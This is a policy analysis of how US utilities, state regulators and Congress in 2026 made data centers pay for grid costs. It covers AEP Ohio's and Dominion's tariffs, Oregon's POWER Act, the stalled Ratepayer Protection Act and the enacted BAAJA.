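
AEP Ohio's contracts last eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years, during which the customer reserves a growing share of its final capacity. With the slowest ramp-up the tariff allows, the data center's minimum payments over 12 years come to about $221 million. Unless it has both a strong credit rating and a lot of cash, it has to guarantee half of that when it signs. It can leave five years after the ramp-up at the earliest, by paying another three years of minimum charges, about $61 million, which is the same minimum it would owe if it stayed for the rest of the initial term.

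Tariff terms vary widely between utilities. Utility Dive's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026) summarizes a brief in which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared 55 tariffs. The load at which a tariff starts to apply ranged from less than 1 megawatt to 150 megawatts. One Entergy Louisiana rate has a five-year minimum contract, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20 years. The average minimum rose from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones.

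Even a 12-year contract is short compared with the life of the equipment. The utility in the earlier example, which spends $900 million on plants and lines with a 30-year life, would still have $540 million to pay off when a 12-year contract ended.

Minimum payments also determine how much capacity a customer pays for, not the price of each kilowatt. A tariff can therefore protect other customers from stranded costs while still charging the data center a price based on average costs. Some tariffs come closer to the Act's cost rule by adding a "hold harmless" provision, which makes the customer cover any gap between what it has paid and what it cost to serve. The researchers found that these provisions were becoming more common, but did not count them among the terms that most tariffs have long included.

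### AEP Ohio's shrinking queue

AEP Ohio applied for its data center tariff in May 2024, while it had a moratorium on new data center connections. Two groups then proposed rival settlements. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the other, which the commission adopted on July 9, 2025 (PUCO, *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). The commission found that data centers carry industry-wide risks "not present with other types of customers" (EPRI, 2025).

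The tariff covers new data centers and expansions above 25 megawatts, a quarter of the Act's threshold. Its minimum charge is based on the combined load of companies with common ownership, so a developer gains less by splitting a project among subsidiaries. A developer that cancels before service begins, or delays by more than a year, has to reimburse the utility for all its construction costs, which would protect other customers as long as the developer could pay.

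*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reported that before the tariff took effect, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. To stay in the queue, each had to pay $10,000 to $100,000 for an engineering study. Developers paid for studies of about 13 gigawatts at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. When the utility presented contracts with the full financial terms, developers signed for 5.6 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the original requests.

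AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which has joined a challenge to the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, replies that the 30 gigawatts was never a real forecast. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff's terms could drive real projects to other states. The drop in requests is consistent with all three explanations. Most developers dropped out before they faced the expensive commitments, over a study fee that is trivial for a company planning a data center, which suggests that many requests were speculative. The later drop, from 13 gigawatts to 5.6, is harder to interpret because a serious developer could also have decided that the contract cost too much.

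The tariff affects other customers less than the drop in requests suggests. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (The Marietta Times, 2026) reports that AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12.2 gigawatts before the tariff and that those customers are exempt for now. More than two-thirds of the utility's contracted data center capacity is therefore exempt from the new terms. AEP expects to serve the total of almost 18 gigawatts by 2035, well above the 8 to 10.5 gigawatts that all its Ohio customers have used at peak in recent years.

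The manufacturers also say that AEP has not lowered the demand forecast it gives PJM. In September 2025, before developers signed their contracts, AEP (2025) told PJM to expect 11.1 gigawatts from the projects that had requested studies, about twice what the developers later signed for. But AEP expected this demand to start in 2031, so it can't explain the high prices in capacity auctions for the years through May 2029.

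An expert witness for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers," according to the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also points out that AEP told investors that minimum payments were raising its revenue. Higher revenue alone doesn't show that other customers are worse off, because data centers may be paying for equipment that those customers would otherwise fund.

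### Dominion Energy's GS-5 class in Virginia

Dominion owns most of its power plants, so Virginia's regulators could set a minimum payment for generation as well as power lines. On November 25, 2025, the State Corporation Commission created the GS-5 rate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts, effective January 1, 2027. Certain large customers will have to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity in their contracts and 60% of the generation capacity, according to the Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users* (2025). If such a customer reserves 200 megawatts and uses 100, it will pay for 170 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity and 120 megawatts of generation capacity.

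The State Corporation Commission ordered a new rate class, GS‑5, for large data center customers. Brian Pratt, the commission's deputy director, told state legislators that the class will include existing customers that meet its thresholds, as well as new ones (Citizen Portal, *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers*).

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 | Ratepayer Protection Act |
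|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25 megawatts | 25 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Minimum contract | 8 years plus ramp-up | 14 years | None specified |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | No percentage, but rates must recover the cost of upgrades |
| Existing data centers | Exempt for now | In the rate class | Exempt unless they sign new agreements |

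GS-5 does not settle how much of Dominion's generation costs data centers should pay as a class. The commission asked Dominion to propose a way to assign those costs in its 2027 rate case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) treats this as a serious omission. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) is more favorable and stresses the "much stronger financial requirements" for large users. Both groups are right, because the minimum payments limit losses from a data center that uses less power than planned, but households could still pay too much for new power plants if the commission divides the costs badly in the 2027 case.

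The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), which created GS-5, also raised Dominion's rates. The utility had requested increases of $822 million for 2026 and a further $345 million for 2027, but the commission approved less. The new rates applied from January 1, 2026, a year before GS-5 was due to take effect.

### Oregon's POWER Act

Oregon has the clearest evidence of a state rule lowering household bills. Its 2025 POWER Act required regulators to put data centers in their own rate class and keep their costs separate from those of other customers. Before the law, data centers served by Portland General Electric paid about 8 cents per kWh and households close to 20 cents, according to a watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). That gap doesn't prove that households subsidized data centers,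 because households cost more to serve per kWh.

In May 2026, Oregon's commission created the new class and approved a "peak growth modifier," which assigns more infrastructure costs to the customer classes whose demand is growing fastest, according to Right Now Oregon's *PGE secures regulatory approval to ensure data centers pay for the growth* (2026). This is closer to incremental pricing than the usual method, which divides costs by each class's total use.

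Moser and Stevens (2026), in a presentation about the order, listed the expected effects on rates:

| Customer | Change in rates |
|---|---|
| Large data centers | +29% |
| Households | −1.3% |
| Small businesses | −3.7% |
| Other commercial customers | −2.2% |
| Industrial customers | −1.5% |

The commission approved the new rates in July. The typical household saves $1.91 a month, or about $23 a year, according to OPB (2026). To pay for energy efficiency upgrades, the commission also adopted a surcharge of 1 cent per kWh on sites of 100 megawatts or more. A data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would pay almost $8.8 million a year in surcharges.

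The law did slightly more than its sponsor, State Representative Andersen, had predicted. Route Fifty's *With electricity bills rising, some states consider new data center laws* (2026) reported Andersen's statement that it would "just" stop future increases and would not change current rates. Current rates fell because Oregon moved costs onto data centers that were already buying power. The Ratepayer Protection Act would not do this, so the $1.91 is a poor guide to what households would save under it.

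Oregon also dealt with the supply of power. A data center can move ahead in PGE's connection queue by paying the full cost of a renewable project that meets the requirements of the state's clean electricity law.

### How many states had acted

As of June 30, 2026, the Smart Electric Power Alliance counted 104 large-load tariffs and service rules in 37 states. That total includes proposals, so it overstates how many states had terms in force. Of the 77 in the Alliance's March count, 51 had been approved, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Utility Dive reported that state regulators approved 29 of these tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 from 2018 through 2024.

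Fewer states had passed laws on the subject, though at least ten had done so by the summer of 2026. In *States are stepping up to protect households from rising energy bills*, Ramanan and Donalds (2026) listed eight in July: Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota, Tennessee and Texas. Two more, Maryland and Missouri, require their commissions to create large-load tariffs, according to a report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025).

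Five of those laws date from 2026. Oklahoma's, the Data Center Consumer Ratepayer Protection Act, requires electricity suppliers to write separate terms for large customers. When the bill passed House committees, it covered new facilities that add at least 75 megawatts, according to OK Energy Today's *Boles Bill to Protect Consumers From Data Center Costs* (2026). New Jersey's law, signed in July, creates a separate class for data centers and lets them secure grid capacity by paying for home efficiency improvements.

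Several important states had no such law. California was still studying the issue, and New York had started a moratorium on data centers above 40 megawatts. In Pennsylvania, a bill to make customers with loads of 25 megawatts or more pay for grid upgrades had narrowly passed the House, 104-95, and awaited action in the Senate, according to MyChesCo's *Will Data Centers Raise Your Electric Bill?*. Ohio and Virginia relied on the commission orders described above.

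Georgia also relied on its commission, which allowed utilities to charge very large customers for the generation and lines those customers need and to require longer contracts. A bill to put these rules into law passed the state House 159-5. Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat, complained that the bill "simply codifies the status quo," Lake Oconee News' *Bill limiting data center costs from being passed on to residents* reported. The commission's rule was already in place when Georgia's average electricity price rose 17.3% in the year to August 2026. The increase may have had other causes, but it shows that such a rule doesn't guarantee stable bills.

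The number of tariffs is also a poor measure of how strict they are. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September 2026 Texas regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave data centers more time to meet deadlines for starting service. AEP Ohio had used a non-refundable fee to remove more than half of the requests in its queue.

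### How much the federal bill would have added

Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, told Roll Call that the bill was useful because it showed bipartisan support for what states and local governments were already doing, but she expected its direct effect to be "more limited" (*Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026). ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, similarly concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" a transition under way as states adopted large-load tariffs (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

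Both judgments fit the direction states were taking. Without a federal requirement, regulators approved twice as many tariffs in 2025 as in the previous seven years combined. After the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill, Representative Latta, one of its supporters, acknowledged that "numerous states," including Ohio, already had such tariffs. The bill would have exempted many utilities in those states from its deadlines. The trend continued after the bill stalled in the Senate. In November, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, promoted a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

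ClearView's view is weaker evidence that states had solved the problem. A tariff applies to one utility, so a state can appear in the count of 37 even if most of its customers have no protection. Minimum payments alone also don't meet the Act's cost rule. Experts told Utility Dive in March that it was too early to know whether the tariffs worked. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that public opposition, changing state policies and the way utilities earn their profits all complicate attempts to discourage speculative projects.

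The case for a federal push is strongest in the 13 states without a proposed tariff in the June count. A required hearing there could still come before the first large contract. Rep. Fedorchak's office offered North Dakota, which makes large customers cover the costs they impose, as a national model. A short federal standard would also give a commission with a small staff a starting point. However, a commission could treat the 100-megawatt threshold as the norm, although Ohio and Virginia chose 25 megawatts.

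Competition between states is another argument for a common standard. *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (pv magazine USA, 2025) notes that states and utilities are competing to attract data centers even as some tighten their terms. A commission may offer weaker terms if it expects strict ones to send a project elsewhere, and its neighbors may then do the same. So far, however, the average minimum contract has become longer, and developers still signed for 5.6 gigawatts under AEP Ohio's terms. This suggests that many companies value access to power enough to accept strict conditions. Competition could have a stronger effect where a rule costs data centers much more.

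Lipman pointed out that a New Jersey bill about grid upgrades would not address the regional supply costs behind the previous year's 20% jump in electricity bills. Requiring data centers to bring their own power plants could help, Lipman told WHYY (*N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*), but if New Jersey did this alone, the data centers would move to a neighboring state. A common rule would remove that risk only if neighboring states had to follow it. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have let each state refuse its standard, which did not require data centers to bring new supply.

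## The House and Senate votes before the midterm elections

The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House almost unanimously, probably in part because states could refuse the standard. Two weeks later, Senate Democrats blocked the bill, mainly for the same reason. Both votes came in the seven weeks before the midterm elections on November 3. The New Republic asked whether the act would lower ordinary people's electricity bills or mainly help vulnerable incumbents look active.

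### From a draft to the House floor

| Date in 2026 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | House energy subcommittee takes up a draft | No vote on the final bill |
| June 18 | Evans and Castor introduce H.R. 9340 | – |
| June 24 | Subcommittee vote | Approved by voice vote |
| July 21 | Energy and Commerce Committee vote | 52-0 |
| September 16 | House vote | 417-3, with two-thirds needed |
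| September 17 | Husted asks the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent | Heinrich objects |
| September 30 | Senate vote on moving to the bill | 57-43, with 60 needed |

The subcommittee used a voice vote, in which members call out yes or no and the chair judges which side has won, so there is no record of how each member voted. PYMNTS described the discussion beforehand as contentious. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the full committee, unexpectedly called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers. His call overshadowed the vote and exposed divisions over how far Congress should go, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

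A bill then goes to the full committee for a markup, a meeting where members can amend it before deciding whether to send it to the House. The committee scheduled its vote for July 1 but delayed it, according to thenote.app's *Bipartisan bill fails to protect US consumers from datacenters’ true costs*. The committee approved the bill on July 21, after limiting it to data centers. Roll Call later dated this vote to June, but the committee's announcement and a same-day report by Davidson (2026), *House committee approves data center energy bill*, both place it in July.

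Several Democrats supported the bill while asking for more. Doris Matsui of California told the committee it was a good starting point but "not enough" (Matsui 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Paul Tonko of New York, who was leading a separate House bill on data center costs, said it would be a mistake for Congress not to go further, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Pallone had called a package that included the Act a "useful first step," Argus Media reported.

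House Republican leaders had not committed to a floor vote in July. Guthrie, the committee's chairman, pressed them to hold one before members left to campaign, and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 10 that they would. They brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure for passing widely supported bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. With 420 members voting, the bill needed 280 votes.

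Suspension also prevents members from offering amendments on the floor. Democrats who wanted a binding rule therefore had to accept the voluntary version or vote against a bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act seven weeks before an election. The 417-3 result shows that almost every member preferred the bill to nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of how many thought it was strong enough.

### The sponsors' case

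Evans told the House that the country needed data centers to compete with China in AI, but that their growth could not come at the expense of people struggling to pay their electricity bills. His office said in *Congressman Gabe Evans Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Americans* that families and small businesses near new data centers could see their electricity costs rise if Congress did not pass the bill. The risk is real, but state commissions could already reduce it without Congress, and those in Ohio and Oregon had begun to do so.

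Castor focused more on what her constituents in Florida were already paying. She told the committee in July that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average over the previous year and a half. Annual federal figures suggest that prices rose less, by about 10% between 2024 and 2026, though bills also depend on how much power people use. The Act would not have reversed past increases.

Husted, who led the effort in the Senate, made the strongest claim for the bill when he told senators before the September 30 vote that it was the only path they could take that day to "lower electricity prices." The bill would not have lowered prices soon, because states would have had two years to decide on the standard. His better argument was that liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans in the House had agreed on the policy.

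None of the three sponsors presented the bill as a way to slow construction. In statements published by the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026), Evans and Castor promised to protect ratepayers while supporting AI infrastructure or criticizing wealthy companies' energy demands. This message could appeal to members who welcomed data centers and to members who distrusted the companies building them, but it offered less to people who did not want a data center nearby under any circumstances.

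### The three votes against it in the House

The three opponents were Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. Tlaib and Ramirez had both taken a harder line on data centers than the bill's sponsors. Tlaib introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on federal land, and Ramirez co-sponsored it, according to *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers*, from Tlaib's office. Food & Water Watch, which opposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, endorsed the ban.

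Tlaib had also criticized a local project in her office's *Tlaib Statement on AI Data Center Vote in Southfield*. She cited water use, pollution and noise, along with the misleading claim that data centers can raise nearby electricity costs by 267%. The Act would not have addressed most of these harms.

Support for tougher restrictions does not fully explain the votes, however. Four other House Democrats co-sponsored Tlaib's ban, and none of them voted against the Act. Neither did Pallone, who wanted a national moratorium, or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who was leading moratorium legislation with Senator Bernie Sanders. Most House critics of data centers evidently saw no conflict in voting for a weak cost rule while asking for a stronger one.

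### Heinrich's objection and his alternative

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Husted sought unanimous consent on September 17, the day after the House vote. Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, objected because he said the bill did not go far enough, and he proposed another measure, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

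Heinrich had introduced his own bill, the GRID Savings Act (S. 5199), on August 3. It would treat very large electricity users more like power plants. A company connecting a new plant to the grid must already go through a detailed review, pay for the upgrades needed to connect safely, and put up money to show that it is serious. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026) argues that the biggest new customers should follow the same basic rules.

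The bill would order FERC to write a national rule on how these customers connect and what they pay. The rule would require guarantees of payment even if a facility closed, according to *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation* (Mitchell Duyshart and Nober, 2026). Customers could also choose to fund major transmission lines in return for transmission service. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* compares the bill with the Ratepayer Protection Act and finds each stronger in some respects.

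| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | State commissions, which could refuse | FERC, which would have to write a rule |
| Threshold | 100 megawatts | Above 150 megawatts |
| Customers | Data centers | Any very large electricity user |
| Costs covered | Generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | Certain transmission upgrades |
| Where it would apply | States that adopted the standard | The interstate grid, which excludes most of Texas |

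Suppose the 500-megawatt data center in the earlier example needs $50 million a year in new power plants and $22 million in new transmission lines. Under average-cost pricing, the utility's other customers would pay 80% of the cost, or $48 each per year. The Ratepayer Protection Act's standard would remove the full $48, but only in a state that adopted it. If Heinrich's rule covered all the new lines, it would remove about $15 per customer whether or not the state agreed. The other $33 is for power plants, which his bill leaves to the states.

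If every state faced those costs, the voluntary standard would save customers more overall only if states with at least 30% of customers adopted it. States that would have charged data centers the full cost anyway wouldn't count toward that 30%. Where utilities own only the wires, the two bills would cover much the same equipment, and Heinrich's would have the clear advantage of being binding.

Heinrich's higher threshold is harder to defend. His bill would not cover a 120-megawatt data center. Latitude Media counted 18 states with an approved tariff written specifically for data centers. Half of those tariffs applied at 50 megawatts or less, and the highest threshold was 100 megawatts. These tariffs could still have covered customers that Heinrich's bill left out, but the federal rule would not have protected anyone from the costs of serving them.

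The bill would also expand FERC's role in an area that states have traditionally controlled. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, argued in October 2025 that FERC already had jurisdiction over large customers connecting to interstate transmission lines. In June 2026, FERC declined to take over the process, and its commissioners, from both parties, unanimously ordered regional grid operators to justify or rework their existing rules. Latitude Media expected this to produce results faster than writing a new national rule.

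Heinrich's bill would reopen that jurisdictional dispute, though a federal statute would give FERC a firmer basis for acting than Wright's directive did. The bill would also avoid the constitutional problem of ordering state commissions to enforce a federal standard. Neither bill would have done much about the higher capacity and energy prices that data centers cause in regional markets.

Heinrich said on a podcast that the GRID Savings Act would be a top priority if Democrats won the Senate and he became committee chair, E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* reported. That prospect gave him a reason to hold out for a stronger bill, and it meant Democrats could gain politically by keeping the issue open until after the election.

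### The Senate vote on September 30

After Heinrich's objection, Majority Leader John Thune needed 60 senators to vote for cloture, which would end debate on whether to take up the bill. Passing the bill would have required further steps. Senators could also have tried to amend it, but any change would have sent it back to the House, whose members had already left Washington to campaign.

Thune got 57 votes, including four from Democrats: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Electricity prices had risen sharply in Georgia over the previous year. Of the two Georgia senators, only Ossoff was up for reelection in November, so the election alone does not explain why both supported the bill.

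Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and a "hollow messaging bill." He said Democrats wanted a law that made data centers cover their own costs. Thune replied that, given the bill's support in the House, it was hard to see any reason to block it except to "deny Republicans another win in an election year," according to Roll Call. *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) had a headline close to Thune's account, while National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) led with the Democrats' charge that the bill was political messaging.

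Thune's argument has some force. The bill was no more voluntary when it reached the Senate than it had been in the House, where Democrats knew that states could refuse the standard. House Democrats held enough seats to deny the bill a two-thirds majority, yet all but three of those who voted supported it.

But Democrats had much more bargaining power in the Senate. If House Democrats had defeated the bill under suspension, Republican leaders could have brought it back under the House's ordinary rules and passed it with a simple majority. In the Senate, 41 members can hold up a bill as long as they stay united, and use the delay to demand changes. A Democrat could reasonably support a weak bill in the House and expect senators to ask for more.

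Schumer's stated reason also became more credible later that day, when senators unveiled the deal that led to BAAJA. Blocking the bill had not ended the effort to pass a law on data center costs, and Husted had been wrong to tell the Senate that "no other options remain." Democrats could still have had an electoral motive, since they could want binding rules and also want to keep Husted from claiming a victory.

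### Public opposition to data centers

Members of both parties had reason to want a vote on the subject. A Gallup poll that Santaliz cited found that 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. In late August, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people a similar question about an AI data center in their community.

| Group | Would oppose a local AI data center |
|---|---|
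| All respondents | 65% |
| Democrats | 76% |
| Independents | 71% |
| Republicans | 52% |

The result among Republicans was awkward for the party because President Trump was defending the projects. On August 31, he wrote that communities opposing data centers were "backwards and poor" and should "let Data Reign." The Ratepayer Protection Act gave Republicans a way to respond to voters without opposing Trump, because it would have put parts of his pledge into law and placed no limit on construction.

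These polls measure opposition to nearby data centers, not support for a rule on electricity rates. The Act would not have addressed objections to noise or water use. The poll on energy prices that ABC News cited is more relevant, but it does not show whether voters wanted a standard that states could refuse.

Opposition to data centers was stronger among Democratic voters, which may have made it easier for Democratic senators to hold out for binding rules. They could tell voters that they had blocked the bill because it was too weak, though Republicans could accuse them of blocking help with electricity costs.

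### How much the election mattered

One possible explanation for the bill's support is that many of its backers faced close elections. Roll Call described its sponsors, Evans and Castor, as among their parties' most vulnerable incumbents. The election forecaster Inside Elections rated Evans's race a toss-up and thought Castor's district leaned slightly Republican after Florida redrew its map. Of the bill's 42 co-sponsors, 35 were Republicans, and many of them were in competitive races, including Jen Kiggans of Virginia, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania.

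The legislative tracker PolicyRisk lists six Republicans who became co-sponsors on September 10, the day Santaliz reported that the House would vote. They included Barrett and David Valadao of California, but also Pat Fallon of Texas and Mike Flood of Nebraska, who represent solidly Republican districts. Members often add their names once a bill is about to pass, so the date is better evidence that they wanted credit than that they feared losing their seats.

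Husted had even more at stake. He was running to finish JD Vance's Senate term against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost Ohio's other Senate seat two years earlier. Husted topped Roll Call's list of the most vulnerable senators, and Brown was attacking his support for data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor. A law that made data centers pay would have given Husted an answer to those attacks. However, he had taken up the issue before the fall campaign, speaking at the White House event for the pledge on March 4 and introducing his own bill in July.

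Republican leaders' change of plan is stronger evidence that the election mattered. Earlier in the year, E&E News reported in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* that Thune's spokesperson had said there were no imminent plans to bring data center bills to a vote. Three Senate proposals had then been referred to committee without a hearing. By September 30, shortly before senators left to campaign, Thune was using scarce floor time to force a vote on one of them, which would put each senator on record even if it failed.

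The House had reasons other than the midterms to vote in mid-September. Congress normally takes a long break in August, so this was one of the first chances to vote on a bill that the committee had approved in late July. Each month of delay also let developers sign more contracts that the Act would not cover.

Electoral motives alone also don't explain the bill's origins. Republicans had written a draft by April, and Democrats were interested but had concerns about its scope and structure, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers agree the data center boom shouldn’t hurt ratepayers*. Castor said at the time that the subject might overcome the usual partisan gridlock. If Republicans had only wanted to protect their own incumbents, they would have had little reason to share the bill with a Democrat whose seat they hoped to win.

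States led by both parties had been moving in the same direction. Latitude Media counted 18 states with data center tariffs, half with Democratic governors and half with Republican ones. Utilities and commissions had adopted many of those rules in proceedings unrelated to congressional campaigns.

The 52-0 and 417-3 votes are inconclusive evidence, though supporters often cite them first. Most of the 417 members who voted yes held safe seats and did not need the bill to win reelection. They also had little to lose by voting for it, because the standard cost the federal government almost nothing, let each state refuse it and exempted existing data centers. Several large technology companies had already promised to meet most of its terms.

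A bill can be useful even if its sponsors have an electoral motive. Voters' anger is one of the main ways a problem gets Congress's attention, and members who fear losing their seats have a strong reason to respond. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warned that if Congress ignored demands for protection from energy costs, "voters will make sure we get it." Evans and Castor could have wanted both to help their constituents and to be seen helping them.

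Members could claim credit on the day of the vote, while any benefit to households would have depended on what state commissions decided later. The compromises that made the bill easy to pass before the election also made its effect on electricity bills uncertain. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported two days after the House vote that even critics who wanted Congress to do more had found no obvious next step.

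## The binding data center rules enacted in December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) charges data centers for transmission through rates that federal regulators control. States therefore cannot refuse those charges, although they could have rejected the standard in the Ratepayer Protection Act. BAAJA also makes data centers pay toward the existing transmission network, a decision the earlier bill left to state commissions. Most of the law, however, is about permits for energy projects, and much of the opposition to it was about permits too.

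### From introduction to signing

Four senators unveiled BAAJA on September 30, after a Senate vote to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act fell three votes short earlier that day. Mike Lee of Utah and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico lead their parties on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island lead theirs on the Environment and Public Works Committee. King, Bower and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* that the four had negotiated for many months, so Heinrich presumably knew a stronger bill was coming when he blocked Husted's first attempt to pass the weaker Ratepayer Protection Act on September 17.

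The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) describes the seven titles of the Senate bill, S. 5653, which cover subjects such as environmental review, endangered species, transmission and historic preservation. The Senate passed the bill 62-33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Chuck Schumer, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted against it.

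The House approved the bill 249-176 on December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*). Congress enacted the text through H.R. 2347, which began as a Ways and Means Committee bill that the House passed by voice vote in April, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Trump signed it on December 3. In *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), the White House promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

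The binding law, BAAJA, divided Congress far more than the voluntary bill, which only three House members had opposed. Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass it in the House, where it would have failed 203-222 if the 46 Democrats who supported it had voted no.

Each party got something from the deal. The law limits lawsuits over permits and narrows reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. According to *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026), the law also protects permits that agencies have already issued, a priority for renewable energy companies and for Democrats who accused the Trump administration of obstructing projects. Federal regulators gained more power to approve large transmission lines.

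The cost rules helped make this deal possible. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) quotes an interview with Jane Flegal, a former Biden White House official, who called accountability for data centers "just table stakes to getting a deal done." Technology companies would pay more for electricity but might get it sooner.

Many Democrats thought that was too little in return. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to wait until January, when their party would be stronger in Congress. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) reported the opposing view that no better deal was possible with a Republican president.

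### What data centers have to pay for

Harder described the main data center terms a week after the bill's introduction, and Edwards added the reporting requirement in November. The table combines their accounts with the existing division of authority between FERC and the states.

| Provision | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Charge data centers for a share of the existing transmission network and for the new transmission they need | FERC, through the rates it approves for utilities |
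| Charge new sites of at least 20 megawatts for the generation, storage, transmission and distribution costs they add | FERC for transmission, mainly states for the rest |
| Charge more than those added costs and use the excess to reduce other bills | FERC and states, if they choose |
| Keep a data center liable for unpaid infrastructure costs after it leaves | Utilities, through rates and contracts |
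| Obtain financial guarantees before building | Utilities |
| Report electricity sales to data centers separately | Utilities |
| Make data centers bring new power supply, limit their use or compete for access | States, if they choose |

The 20-megawatt threshold is a fifth of the Ratepayer Protection Act's, so the law covers mid-sized sites that the earlier bill would have missed. The threshold is also slightly lower than the 25 megawatts that regulators chose in Ohio and Virginia.

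The exit rule could protect other customers for longer than a typical state tariff would. In an earlier example, a utility that spent $900 million on equipment with a 30-year life still had $540 million to recover after a 12-year contract. Under the terms Harder described, the data center would remain liable for that balance if it left. Other customers would be protected only if the company or its guarantor could still pay.

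The power to charge more than incremental cost addresses a problem that the Ratepayer Protection Act did not. In the earlier example of a 500-megawatt data center, a higher regional capacity price cost other customers $36.5 million a year even when the data center paid for all its upgrades. A commission could also charge the data center that amount and credit it to everyone else's bills, but customers of neighboring utilities would still pay the higher capacity price. A state could instead require the data center to bring new supply, which might keep the price from rising.

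### How binding the rules are

The duties are clearest for transmission. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, published on the day of the unveiling, data centers would have to pay all their associated transmission costs, "rather than relying on a voluntary structure."

Accounts differ on how the bill treats the other costs. King and colleagues write that it explicitly prohibits charging other customers for data center costs. But *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Ratepayer Protection Floor" of additional policies that states could implement. States may therefore keep more freedom over the cost of new power plants and local wires than over transmission. Congress cannot order state commissions to run a federal program,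 so any binding rule on those costs has to apply directly to companies or work through federal regulators.

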